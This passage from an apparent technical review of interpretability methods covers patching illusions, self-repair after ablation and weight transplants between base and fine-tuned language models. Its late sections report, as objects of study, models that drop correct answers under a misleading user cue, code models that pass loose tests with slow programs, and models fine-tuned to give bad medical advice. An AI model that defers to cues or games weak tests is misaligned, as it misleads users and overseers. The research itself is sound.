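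In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised the more basic objection to interventions on directions and subspaces that patching a subspace can change the model's behaviour through a direction the intact model does not use. According to the summary in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse*, the usual checks for sufficiency and necessity do not detect this illusion.

A small example shows how that is possible. In it, a layer outputs two numbers. The first is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but no later component uses it. Later components add the second number to the margin for "yes", but it is always 0. The rest of the network supplies a margin of 0.4 when the right answer is "yes" and −0.4 when it is "no". The layer therefore plays no part in the decision.

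The direction $\hat v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ mixes the unused signal with the dormant one. Patching along $\hat v$ from a "yes" prompt into a "no" prompt changes the layer's output from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The margin rises from −0.4 to 0.6 and the model answers "yes", so the direction looks sufficient. Projecting $\hat v$ out on a "yes" prompt changes the output from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$. The margin drops from 0.4 to −0.1 and the model answers "no", so the direction also looks necessary.

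Patching the layer's whole output reveals the problem. The patch changes $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, which doesn't affect the margin because the second number stays at 0. If patching a subspace has a much larger effect than patching the entire component, the experimenter should suspect a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues had defined an illusion too broadly, so that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

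In the example, the result depends on which direction is removed. The difference between the average "yes" and "no" activations points along $(1,0)$, and removing that direction changes nothing, as it should. Removing $(0,1)$, the direction that later components read, changes nothing either. Jalal-Kamali's direction was a difference of averages, and the sign direction came from the unembedding matrix, so neither study searched for a direction by its effect on the answer. Methods that do search that way, including SCALPEL's training, can select a mixture like $\hat v$ because it has a large effect on the output.

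## How later layers offset a removal

After an ablation, later layers sometimes change their output in a way that offsets part of the effect. Researchers call this self-repair, although the weights don't change. The earliest reports attributed it to backup components that become active when the usual ones are removed. More recent evidence suggests that much of it comes from components that normally lower the answer's score, and lower it less when the ablation has already reduced it.

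### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues reported the first clear case in 2022, while working out how GPT-2 small completes the earlier sentence about Mary, John and the apple. The answer, "John", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A few attention heads, the name movers, copy the missing name to the final position. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to contribute the name instead.

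GPT-2 also has negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name that the name movers raise. Ablating the name movers weakened this effect. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues explained why for one negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10. It suppresses whatever token the model is already predicting, a behaviour they called copy suppression. Without the name movers, the residual stream reaching this head predicts "John" less strongly, so the head suppresses "John" less. Part of the recovery therefore comes from weaker suppression rather than from another head taking over the name movers' role.

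The backup heads also do more than stand in for removed heads, so the name "backup" describes their behaviour on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these heads sometimes move names in the intact model on more general text. The heads also began moving names on the original task when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

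### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this self-repair. Dropout disables random parts of the network at each training step, which should favour models that can cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Later layers offset removals in this model too, so self-repair does not require dropout.

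The experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues resample-ablated one attention or feed-forward layer at the final position and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. The output from a single substitute prompt can raise or lower that logit by chance, so they averaged the results over 15 substitute prompts.

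The study then compared each layer's total effect with its direct effect. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

"The Hydra Effect" measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In its main examples, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Many late feed-forward layers lowered the logit of the top token in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation.

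The compensation for a removal is the sum of these changes over all later layers:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{\text{later layers } l}\big(\mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}}-\mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{intact}}\big).$$

Across prompts, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. A middle layer that contributes 2.0 logits would therefore appear to contribute about 0.6. Compensation was incomplete on average for every layer past the 13th of 32. It was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from feed-forward layers that suppressed the top token less. When the ablated layer was earlier, attention layers accounted for more of the compensation.

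The method provides little information about the earliest layers. Ablating them caused a lot of damage, but they contributed almost nothing directly to the answer, so later layers had little direct contribution to replace.

### Taking over and easing off

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate self-repair, in which a later component takes over from a removed one, from erasure, in which a later component that normally counteracts the removed one eases off. In an invented example, an earlier component A adds 1.0 to the margin, and B is a later component. Under erasure, B normally writes −0.7 in response to A and writes nothing if A is missing. Under self-repair, B normally writes nothing but writes 0.7 if A is missing. Removing A lowers the margin by 0.3 in both cases, so the size of the drop doesn't distinguish them.

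| Contribution of A and B to the margin | B suppresses A's signal | B takes over from A |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Without A | 0 | 0.7 |
| Without B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without A and B | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, removing A lowers the margin by only 0.3, although A adds 1.0 directly, and the interaction term for the two removals is −0.7. The pair still supports the answer after A is removed if B compensates by adding support of its own, but contributes nothing if B only stops suppressing the answer. In the second case, A and B together added only 0.3 to the margin before the ablation, which removed all of it, so any behaviour that survives depends on other components.

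Removing B from the intact model distinguishes the two cases. The margin rises if B was suppressing A's signal and stays the same if B was an inactive backup.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a large intervention, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual attention heads while the models read general text, up to a million tokens of it. They used GPT-2, Llama-7B and several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models for research. For each head, they measured

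$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens to which they contributed most. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. One head in Pythia-410M often contributed substantially to the correct token, but the size of its contribution barely predicted how much the logit would change when the head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule.

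#### Normalisation

One cause they identified involves no later head or neuron at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes it longer. Removing that head shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$, and whatever remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

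$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half of the head's contribution.

The logit margin is less sensitive to this effect because the competing answer's logit grows too. If that logit is 13, it rises by 0.26, so normalisation adds only 0.04 back to the margin between the two answers. If the margin were 10, it would add back 0.2.

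The results also depend on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer of the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. They note that the capped figure could partly reflect normalisation outweighing the head's whole contribution on about 30% of tokens.

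#### Anti-erasure neurons

The other cause is the reduced suppression that the Hydra study had found in whole feed-forward layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons and called it anti-erasure.

A few neurons can account for much of the later layers' response to a removal. The final feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the most responsive one offset at least 10% of the tested head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layers examined also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. An experimenter therefore can't rule out this kind of repair by disabling a fixed set of neurons.

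Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft prediction, and each layer reduces its remaining error. If an earlier head fails to do a task, the error remains and a later head with the same ability may correct it. One head in GPT-2 medium fits the hypothesis, because it contributed less when they added its own output to its input. Other heads don't fit, such as induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text and don't seem to undergo repair.

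### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

An ablation gives two measurements, one with the component and one without it. These cannot show whether a later component changed only after the damage passed some threshold or changed steadily as the signal weakened. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varies the strength of the signal to find out.

They asked models whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". They measured the logit margin of the correct verdict over the wrong one. In each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), they found one or two feed-forward neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the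 partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%.

#### The dose

Let $a$ be a core neuron's normal activation on a statement and $m$ the midpoint between $a$ and its activation on the partner. If the experimenter sets the neuron to $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda=\frac{v-m}{a-m}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron has its normal activation. At $\lambda=0$ it carries no information about which of the two statements is in the input. At $\lambda=-1$ it has the activation it would normally have on the other statement, so it signals the opposite verdict.

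An ordinary ablation also delivers a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m=4$. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is twice the strength of the opposite signal. On the false statement the dose is $(0-4)/(2-4)=2$, which strengthens the correct signal. For another pair, with activations of 4.2 on the true statement and 3.8 on the false one, zero ablation of the true statement gives a dose of −20. The dose from mean ablation also varies. If the average over the dataset is 4.5, the dose is 0.25 on the first true statement and 2.5 on the second.

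#### The law

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much one later unit contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where the core neurons received the same dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. This contribution, $E$, is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between $\lambda=-1$ and $\lambda=1$, it was close to a straight line:

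$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons carry no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core neurons' signal, and in which direction.

For an invented neuron with own = −0.2 and $\gamma=-0.8$, the contributions are:

| Dose $\lambda$ | Contribution $E$ | Effect on the correct verdict |
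|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −1.0 | Opposes it |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | Opposes it |
| 0 | −0.2 | Opposes it slightly |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | Supports it slightly |
| −1 | +0.6 | Supports it |

On a true statement, the core neurons normally push the model towards "True", and this neuron pushes back towards "False". At a dose of −1, the core neurons push towards "False", so this neuron pushes towards "True". It responds to the core neurons in the same way at every dose, though an experimenter who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that it had switched on to restore the correct answer.

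Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe self-repair as the release of opposition that was already present. They call units with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays. A relay passes on the core neurons' signal, so it contributes less as that signal weakens.

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes words such as "wrong", does offset the removal. As the dose fell from 1 (normal) to −1, the neuron's contribution rose from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements and from −0.72 to +0.61 on false ones. The fitted slope was −0.73, but the straight line is only an approximation. For true statements at the normal dose, it gives −1.06 instead of −1.42.

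In a sample of 50 pairs, this one neuron restored 17% of the margin lost at $\lambda=-1$ on true statements and 25% on false ones. The corresponding counterweight neuron in Llama supplied only 1.7% of the margin that remained on true statements, and the one in Qwen still opposed the verdict at $\lambda=-1$.

The account may also explain why a model would devote weights to compensating for ablation, which never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues raised this question in the Hydra study and guessed that components might occasionally fail by accident during training, which would favour models that could compensate. That explanation is unnecessary if later units respond in proportion to a signal's strength, because signal strength already varies between ordinary prompts.

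#### Results in five models

Ahmad and colleagues chose which later units to test by searching the weights for neurons and parts of attention heads that promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. They tested 81 units that the core neurons could influence. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

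They fitted each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. On the new measurements, $R^2$ was 0.65 for Mistral, 0.80 for Gemma, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than each unit's average. One of Mistral's strongest counterweights scored about 0.

The weights give some independent support for a fixed connection. Units whose read weights aligned more closely with the core neurons' write vectors tended to have steeper slopes. Rank correlations within individual models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. But alignment predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope. The strongest counterweights also responded in the base versions of the four models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

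The fifth model was GPT-2 small, tested on the task where research on self-repair began. Ahmad and colleagues treated two name movers in layer 9 as the core and varied their signal between the two names. Seven of the ten heads that this could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They included five of the seven backup heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The copy-suppression head's slope was far steeper, at −0.89. None of the 12 heads that the name movers could not affect had a reliable slope.

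Two of the remaining three heads hardly responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a nonlinear response, which became almost linear when the experimenters also controlled the copy-suppression head, which had been absorbing most of the signal.

### Does a standing opposition explain self-repair?

The strongest evidence for the account is that contributions changed gradually at doses within the normal range. A backup that starts only after serious damage should stay flat at first and then rise. However, the test at 0.5 and −0.5 gives little reason to prefer a straight line over other smooth curves, since a quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The line is still a fair summary because the curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes.

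The tests also compare averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, its average contribution could still rise smoothly. Ruling this out would require measuring single prompts at many doses.

"Standing opposition" doesn't fit every counterweight, either. A negative slope means only that a unit becomes more helpful as the core signal weakens, and some such units already help at the normal dose. In the fit for one attention direction in Mistral, the contribution rises from 0.22 at the normal dose to 0.39 at −1, which is more like a backup that is always partly on. The slopes of GPT-2's backup heads therefore don't show by themselves that those heads normally oppose the answer.

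The law also holds only between −1 and 1. Below −1, most units responded less than the line predicts. Zero ablation often gives doses outside this range, as in the example with activations of 6 and 2, so we can't use the law to predict the amount of repair there. Even within the range, only the core neuron's activation is realistic. The rest of the stream still comes from the original statement, and the two may never occur together in normal use.

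In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task at one token position, using units chosen because their vocabulary was readable. Other units might include a different proportion of counterweights or behave in another way. They argue that self-repair has a single mechanism and that uncontrolled doses make it look noisy, but they have not tested this on the ordinary text where Rushing and Nanda found the noise.

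Normalisation also had a much smaller role. For one prominent counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, changes in normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half the cases they would have moved it in the opposite direction. The earlier estimate of about 30% is compatible with this result because it was a share of a removed head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with another, so the residual stream vector did not have to get shorter. They accept that deletion usually shortens it, and recommend controlling for normalisation in ablation experiments.

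The evidence supports a standing response as the main explanation for the verdict task and for much of the repair in GPT-2's name-moving circuit, but it does not yet show that all self-repair works this way.

### Ranking components by ablation

Self-repair can cause ablation to rank components in the wrong order of importance. Suppose component A contributes 3.0 to the margin and later layers restore 70% of it after A is removed, while component B contributes 1.2 and nothing compensates for its loss. Removing A lowers the margin by 0.9 and removing B lowers it by 1.2, so B ranks higher.

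McGrath and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for automated searches that repeatedly remove the least important component and measure again. They also suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair, though borderline components may still be misclassified.

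Ranking by direct effect isn't a safe alternative. It misses components that work entirely through later layers, and it overstates those whose output later layers suppress. Comparing both measures is more informative. An experimenter can find the source of any difference as follows:

1. Record the output of every later component, and the final normalisation factor, in the intact run.
2. Ablate the component with everything after it free to respond. The change in the margin is the total effect.
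3. Repeat the ablation with all later components and the normalisation factor held at their recorded values. The change is now the direct effect.
4. Release the normalisation factor, then the later components one group at a time, and note how much of the margin each restores.

The shares in the last step can depend on the order in which the later components are released, because these components also respond to one another. Resample ablation requires several substitutes for each prompt, and the experimenter should report the margin for individual prompts as well as the average. If the behaviour has a natural opposite, as true has false, the experimenter can also repeat the measurement at several doses.

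Holding a suspected backup at its recorded output also separates self-repair from redundancy, because a redundant copy's output never changed in the first place.

Unlike a redundant copy, a counterweight cannot produce the behaviour on its own. The invented neuron above contributes −0.2 when the core neurons carry no signal, so installing it alone would push the model slightly away from the answer. An increase in a component's contribution after an ablation is therefore not evidence that the component stores the behaviour.

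## Moving fine-tuned weights between models

A more direct way to test whether a component stores a learned behaviour is to copy its fine-tuned weights into a model that never learned it. Such a weight transplant requires two models with the same architecture, usually one model before and after fine-tuning. The researcher gives selected weights in the original model their fine-tuned values, leaves the others alone and scores the behaviour again. If $S$ is the score, the transplant recovers this fraction of what fine-tuning added:

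$$R=\frac{S_{\text{mixed}}-S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}}-S_{\text{original}}}.$$

In the "Sydney" example, the logit margin was −4 in the original model, 8 in the fine-tuned model and 2 in the original model with the fine-tuned layer 10. Layer 10 therefore recovers half of the increase. If the score records only the answer, layer 10 recovers all of the behaviour, because a margin of 2 is enough for the model to output "Sydney".

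### What a transplant tests

Unlike activation patching, a transplant cannot carry over changes from earlier layers, so any change in the score must come from the moved weights. Patching also overwrites what earlier computations produced at that point (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*), whereas a transplant leaves those computations running.

The method still assumes that both models represent a given feature along the same direction. This usually holds, at least roughly, when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Two models that started from different random weights could use unrelated directions, and a layer moved between them would then process its input incorrectly.

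The receiving model also has to supply the input that the moved weights depend on. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 8 write a marker along a previously unused direction whenever a prompt mentions a certain film, and makes layer 20 add 6 to the margin for the right actor when the marker is present, raising it from −3 to 3.

| Fine-tuned layers | Margin | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0% |
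| Layer 8 only | −3 | 0% |
| Layer 20 only | −3 | 0% |
| Both | 3 | 100% |

Installing either layer's fine-tuned weights alone has no effect, although the behaviour depends on both layers. The reverse transplant, described earlier as reversion, shows this dependence, because restoring either layer's original weights in the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour. A null result from installing one component therefore doesn't show that its weights are irrelevant.

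Nobody trained the mixed model as a whole, so it may work badly for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Nief and colleagues found that their mixed models sometimes assigned most of the probability to punctuation or common words such as "the". Transplants therefore need the same controls as ablations, namely random sets of weights of the same size and an unrelated task.

### Skill grafting

Panigrahi and colleagues used transplants in 2023 to find out how few weights a new skill needs. They worked with encoder models, which read a whole passage and classify it instead of writing text. For each weight $i$, a mask $\gamma_i$ determines which value the grafted model uses:

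$$\tilde\theta_i=\begin{cases}\theta_i^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_i=0\\ \theta_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_i=1.\end{cases}$$

"Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models" trained a mask to choose which fine-tuned weights to copy into the pretrained model, aiming to keep performance high while selecting few weights. Copying about 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. In a model with 100 million weights, that would be about 10,000 weights.

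This result shows that a very small set of weights can be enough to produce the skill, but not that fine-tuning stored the skill only in those weights. The mask search finds one set that works, and other sets might work equally well. Choosing weights by their effect on the task is also a form of training on the task, so the grafted model's performance may overstate how much those weights matter in the fine-tuned model.

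### Two routes to a new fact

Nief and colleagues extended this design by varying the weights by token position, a method they call dynamic weight grafting. A generative language model processes tokens from left to right and saves the attention keys and values at each position for use at later positions. The experimenters could therefore use fine-tuned weights for one token and the original weights for the next.

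They fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters: Gemma 1.1, Llama 3.2, GPT-2 XL and Pythia. For the main dataset, they invented 1,000 films, paired two real actors in each and wrote about ten training texts per film. The test prompts had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right actor's name was among the model's five most likely tokens.

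The important positions were the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. Fine-tuned weights can add information about the co-star to the residual stream at the name, and attention can then carry it forward. Nief and colleagues call this enrichment. In what they call recall, fine-tuned weights at the last token can instead retrieve the co-star from a name that the original weights processed.

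| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name and last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Name only | Partial recovery in some cases |
| All except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| All except the name and last token | Near zero in all four |

The last row rules out most other routes for this kind of prompt. With fine-tuned weights at all the other positions, the models did about as badly as before fine-tuning. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore calls the two routes together necessary and sufficient.

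Whether either route is enough alone depends on the model. Gemma, Llama and Pythia scored near zero with original weights at the last token, even though the fine-tuned model had processed the name and the other tokens after it, so enrichment alone was evidently not enough in those models. GPT-2 XL did much better in this test and had the strongest enrichment route. Nief and colleagues suggest that it may help that GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, more than the other models.

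The top-five score makes the single routes look stronger than they would be in use. In one Gemma example with only the last token grafted, the model gave "John" a probability of 0.901 and the right name, "Uta", 0.008. This counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. Stricter cutoffs gave the same overall pattern, but each route alone was weaker. Gentler fine-tuning, with a lower learning rate and ordinary text mixed into the training data, also weakened the single routes. The 53% is therefore specific to this training recipe and cutoff, while the failure without either position depends less on them.

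The results were similar for invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts, where fine-tuning had to overwrite what the model had already learned. Nief and colleagues also report that the pattern held when Gemma learned from Wikipedia articles about films released after the model.

### Inside the last-token route

Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models to find the components behind recall. A model that has only seen sentences in which Werner Herzog's name comes before Nicolas Cage's usually can't recall Herzog when given Cage. The researchers fine-tuned one model on pairs of actors in one order and another on both orders. Both models learned the same kind of task, but only the second could recall the reversed pairs. The researchers then moved parts of the second model into the first for the computation at the last token.

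In Gemma and Llama, most of the ability transferred with the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network and the attention output matrices, which write the heads' results to the residual stream. Leaving out the output matrices lowered top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The other attention weights mattered little here, presumably because the receiving model had already learned which tokens to attend to.

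Nief and colleagues had expected either the up projection or the down projection to matter more. Moving either one with the attention output matrices recovered some of the ability, but good performance required moving both. We would expect this from the three-factor example, since the new down vectors and the new activations each have less effect without the other.

A second experiment moved weights from two fine-tuned models into the original model. Attention weights, applied at both the name and the last token, came from a model that had learned to answer such questions about other actors. Output matrices and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, applied at the last token, came from a model that had learned the tested pairs. The hybrid's top-five accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. The skill of answering this type of question and the facts themselves can therefore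 come, at least in part, from different fine-tuning runs.

Moving more fine-tuned weights did not always increase the recovered fraction. In Gemma, moving only the output matrices and feed-forward layers worked better than moving the complete layers. An experimenter therefore cannot divide the recovered fraction among components without deciding how to treat their interactions.

### Transplants of single neurons

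Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models on instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing in capital letters. They moved whole neurons as well as the query and output weights of attention heads.

Checking written answers after every transplant would be slow and noisy, so Sun and colleagues scored most transplants inside the network. They ran the tuned model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at a chosen middle-to-late layer. This gave a vector $v$ for each instruction. If $F(M,x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and model $M$'s residual stream on prompt $x$, the score for component $c$ is

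$$E(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}+c},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right].$$

Here $M_{\text{base}+c}$ is the base model with component $c$'s weights replaced by those from the tuned model. For example, if the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, transplanting $c$ recovers a quarter of the gap.

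Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues therefore also used an approximation that multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of $F$ in the base model and adds up the products. This took 6 seconds for the small model and 28 seconds for the large one. The approximate and exact lists of the top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in the small model but only 49% in the large one. The approximation is also linear, so it leaves out interactions and would miss 31% of the gain in the three-factor example.

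Weight transplants and activation patching identified different components. For the capital-letters instruction, patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while transplants picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring the heads alone recovered little of it. Ablating and restoring the early neurons both had larger effects. Sun and colleagues conclude that these neurons are candidate sources of the instruction signal and that the heads gather and route it. Tracing backwards from the 20 most important heads led to many of the same neurons; the overlap averaged 35% across six instructions in the 3-billion-parameter model.

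Ablating a fairly small group of the early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, although none of them accounted for the behaviour alone. The effects of ablating later neurons added up more evenly.

Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons by the effect of only some of their weights (gate, up, down, or gate and up together), then restored the neurons each ranking selected. The ranking from gate and up together selected the neurons that restored the most. The ranking from up alone did better than the one from gate alone, and the ranking from down alone had much less in common with the ranking from whole neurons.

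Changes in the down vectors are a poor guide to which neurons matter, but the vectors themselves may still be important. When only the gate and up weights come from the tuned model, the neuron still writes along its original down vector, so the score already reflects where it writes. The finding is consistent with instruction tuning mostly changing when existing neurons respond, though a ranking of neurons is indirect evidence for that.

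The scores depend on the internal vector $v$, which limits what they can show. A transplant could move the residual stream towards $v$ without making the model follow the instruction, or restore the behaviour in a way that $v$ does not capture. Weights after the layer where Sun and colleagues measured $v$ can't affect the score, so they assessed later components by their effect on the output probabilities. They did check selected groups of components against actual instruction following. But they kept only the six instructions for which they could find a vector that worked reliably, and other instructions may be organised differently.

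### Identities, slow programs and misleading cues

Other transplants from 2026 moved whole layers or groups of heads. They show that where weights change can be only loosely related to where a behaviour sits.

*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text. After fine-tuning on profiles of individuals, the model could answer questions such as where the person in a photograph lives. The researchers moved fine-tuned weights into the original model and measured the log-probability of the right answer. Moving only the feed-forward weights recovered about 80% of the gain from moving both feed-forward and attention weights, while moving only the attention weights recovered 58%.

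These shares sum to 138%, so the contribution of each type depends on which weights have already been moved. Adding attention weights to a model that has the new feed-forward weights raises recovery by 20 points, from 80% to 100%, while adding feed-forward weights second raises it by 42 points. The feed-forward share is larger in either order, which supports Ko and colleagues' conclusion that identity information sits mainly in those layers. But feed-forward layers also have about twice as many weights as attention in a model like this, so the transplants were not of equal size.

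An overlap like this can appear even if the two types of weight don't hold duplicate information, because log-probability cannot rise above zero and later improvements therefore raise it less. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the margin for the right one is −4, and each of two transplants adds 4. The log-probability is −4.02 at first, −0.69 after either transplant and −0.02 after both. Either transplant alone recovers 83% of the full gain, even though their contributions to the margin add up.

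The same ceiling affects the layer-by-layer result. Ko and colleagues moved the feed-forward weights of layer 0, then of layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each additional layer raised the score. The gain peaked at layers 8 to 15. The score had less room to rise by the time they added the late layers, so this order may understate what those layers can do alone.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a code-writing model trained by reinforcement learning on stricter or looser tests. The looser tests used only small inputs, so slow programs could pass. On hard problems, the versions trained on looser tests exceeded time or memory limits more often, while those trained on stricter tests gave more wrong answers. Both solved about the same number of problems.

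Exchanging only the middle half of the layers between the two versions reproduced the whole shift in behaviour. The weight differences were spread almost evenly over most layers, so they would not have singled out that half. It is still a large region that includes both attention and feed-forward weights, so the result only slightly narrows down where the behaviour sits.

Zheng and colleagues also averaged all the weights of the two versions in different proportions. The kind of failure changed smoothly with the proportions, while the share of solved problems barely changed. This is some evidence that combining weights from closely related models can produce a working model, although averaging all the weights is different from exchanging a few layers.

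*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) most clearly separates the components that matter for a behaviour from the weights that fine-tuning changed. It studies models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs on the same prompt without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of these switched answers. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

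Gupta and colleagues then replaced the query and output weights of the heads in the aligned models with those from the base models. The models followed cues about as often as before. The heads are like the layer 7 head in the "Sydney" example, which fine-tuning did not change even though the answer depends on it. Most of the base models also followed cues when the prompt was plain text instead of a chat, which fits the view that the heads acquired this role before alignment training.

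A null result like this could mean that copying weights never has much effect in these models. To check, Gupta and colleagues copied the early layers of a model from the first stage of instruction tuning into its base model, and the base model gave in more often. So weights outside the key heads can change the behaviour. The copied layers contained both attention and feed-forward weights, and the test doesn't show which mattered.

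About 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, were enough to make a Llama base model give in to cues in a chat at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Reinforcement learning later strengthened the effect of cues. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after reinforcement learning, each model moved 61% to 73% of the way towards the other. Attention patterns depend on inputs as well as weights, so the swap does not locate the weight changes behind the difference.

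### Repairing bad medical advice

An exploratory experiment from 2026 moved activations instead of weights between models. It used versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt, then copied parts of the original's activations into the fine-tuned model. The experiment used one fine-tuned version of each model and one random seed, so the numbers are best read as a worked example.

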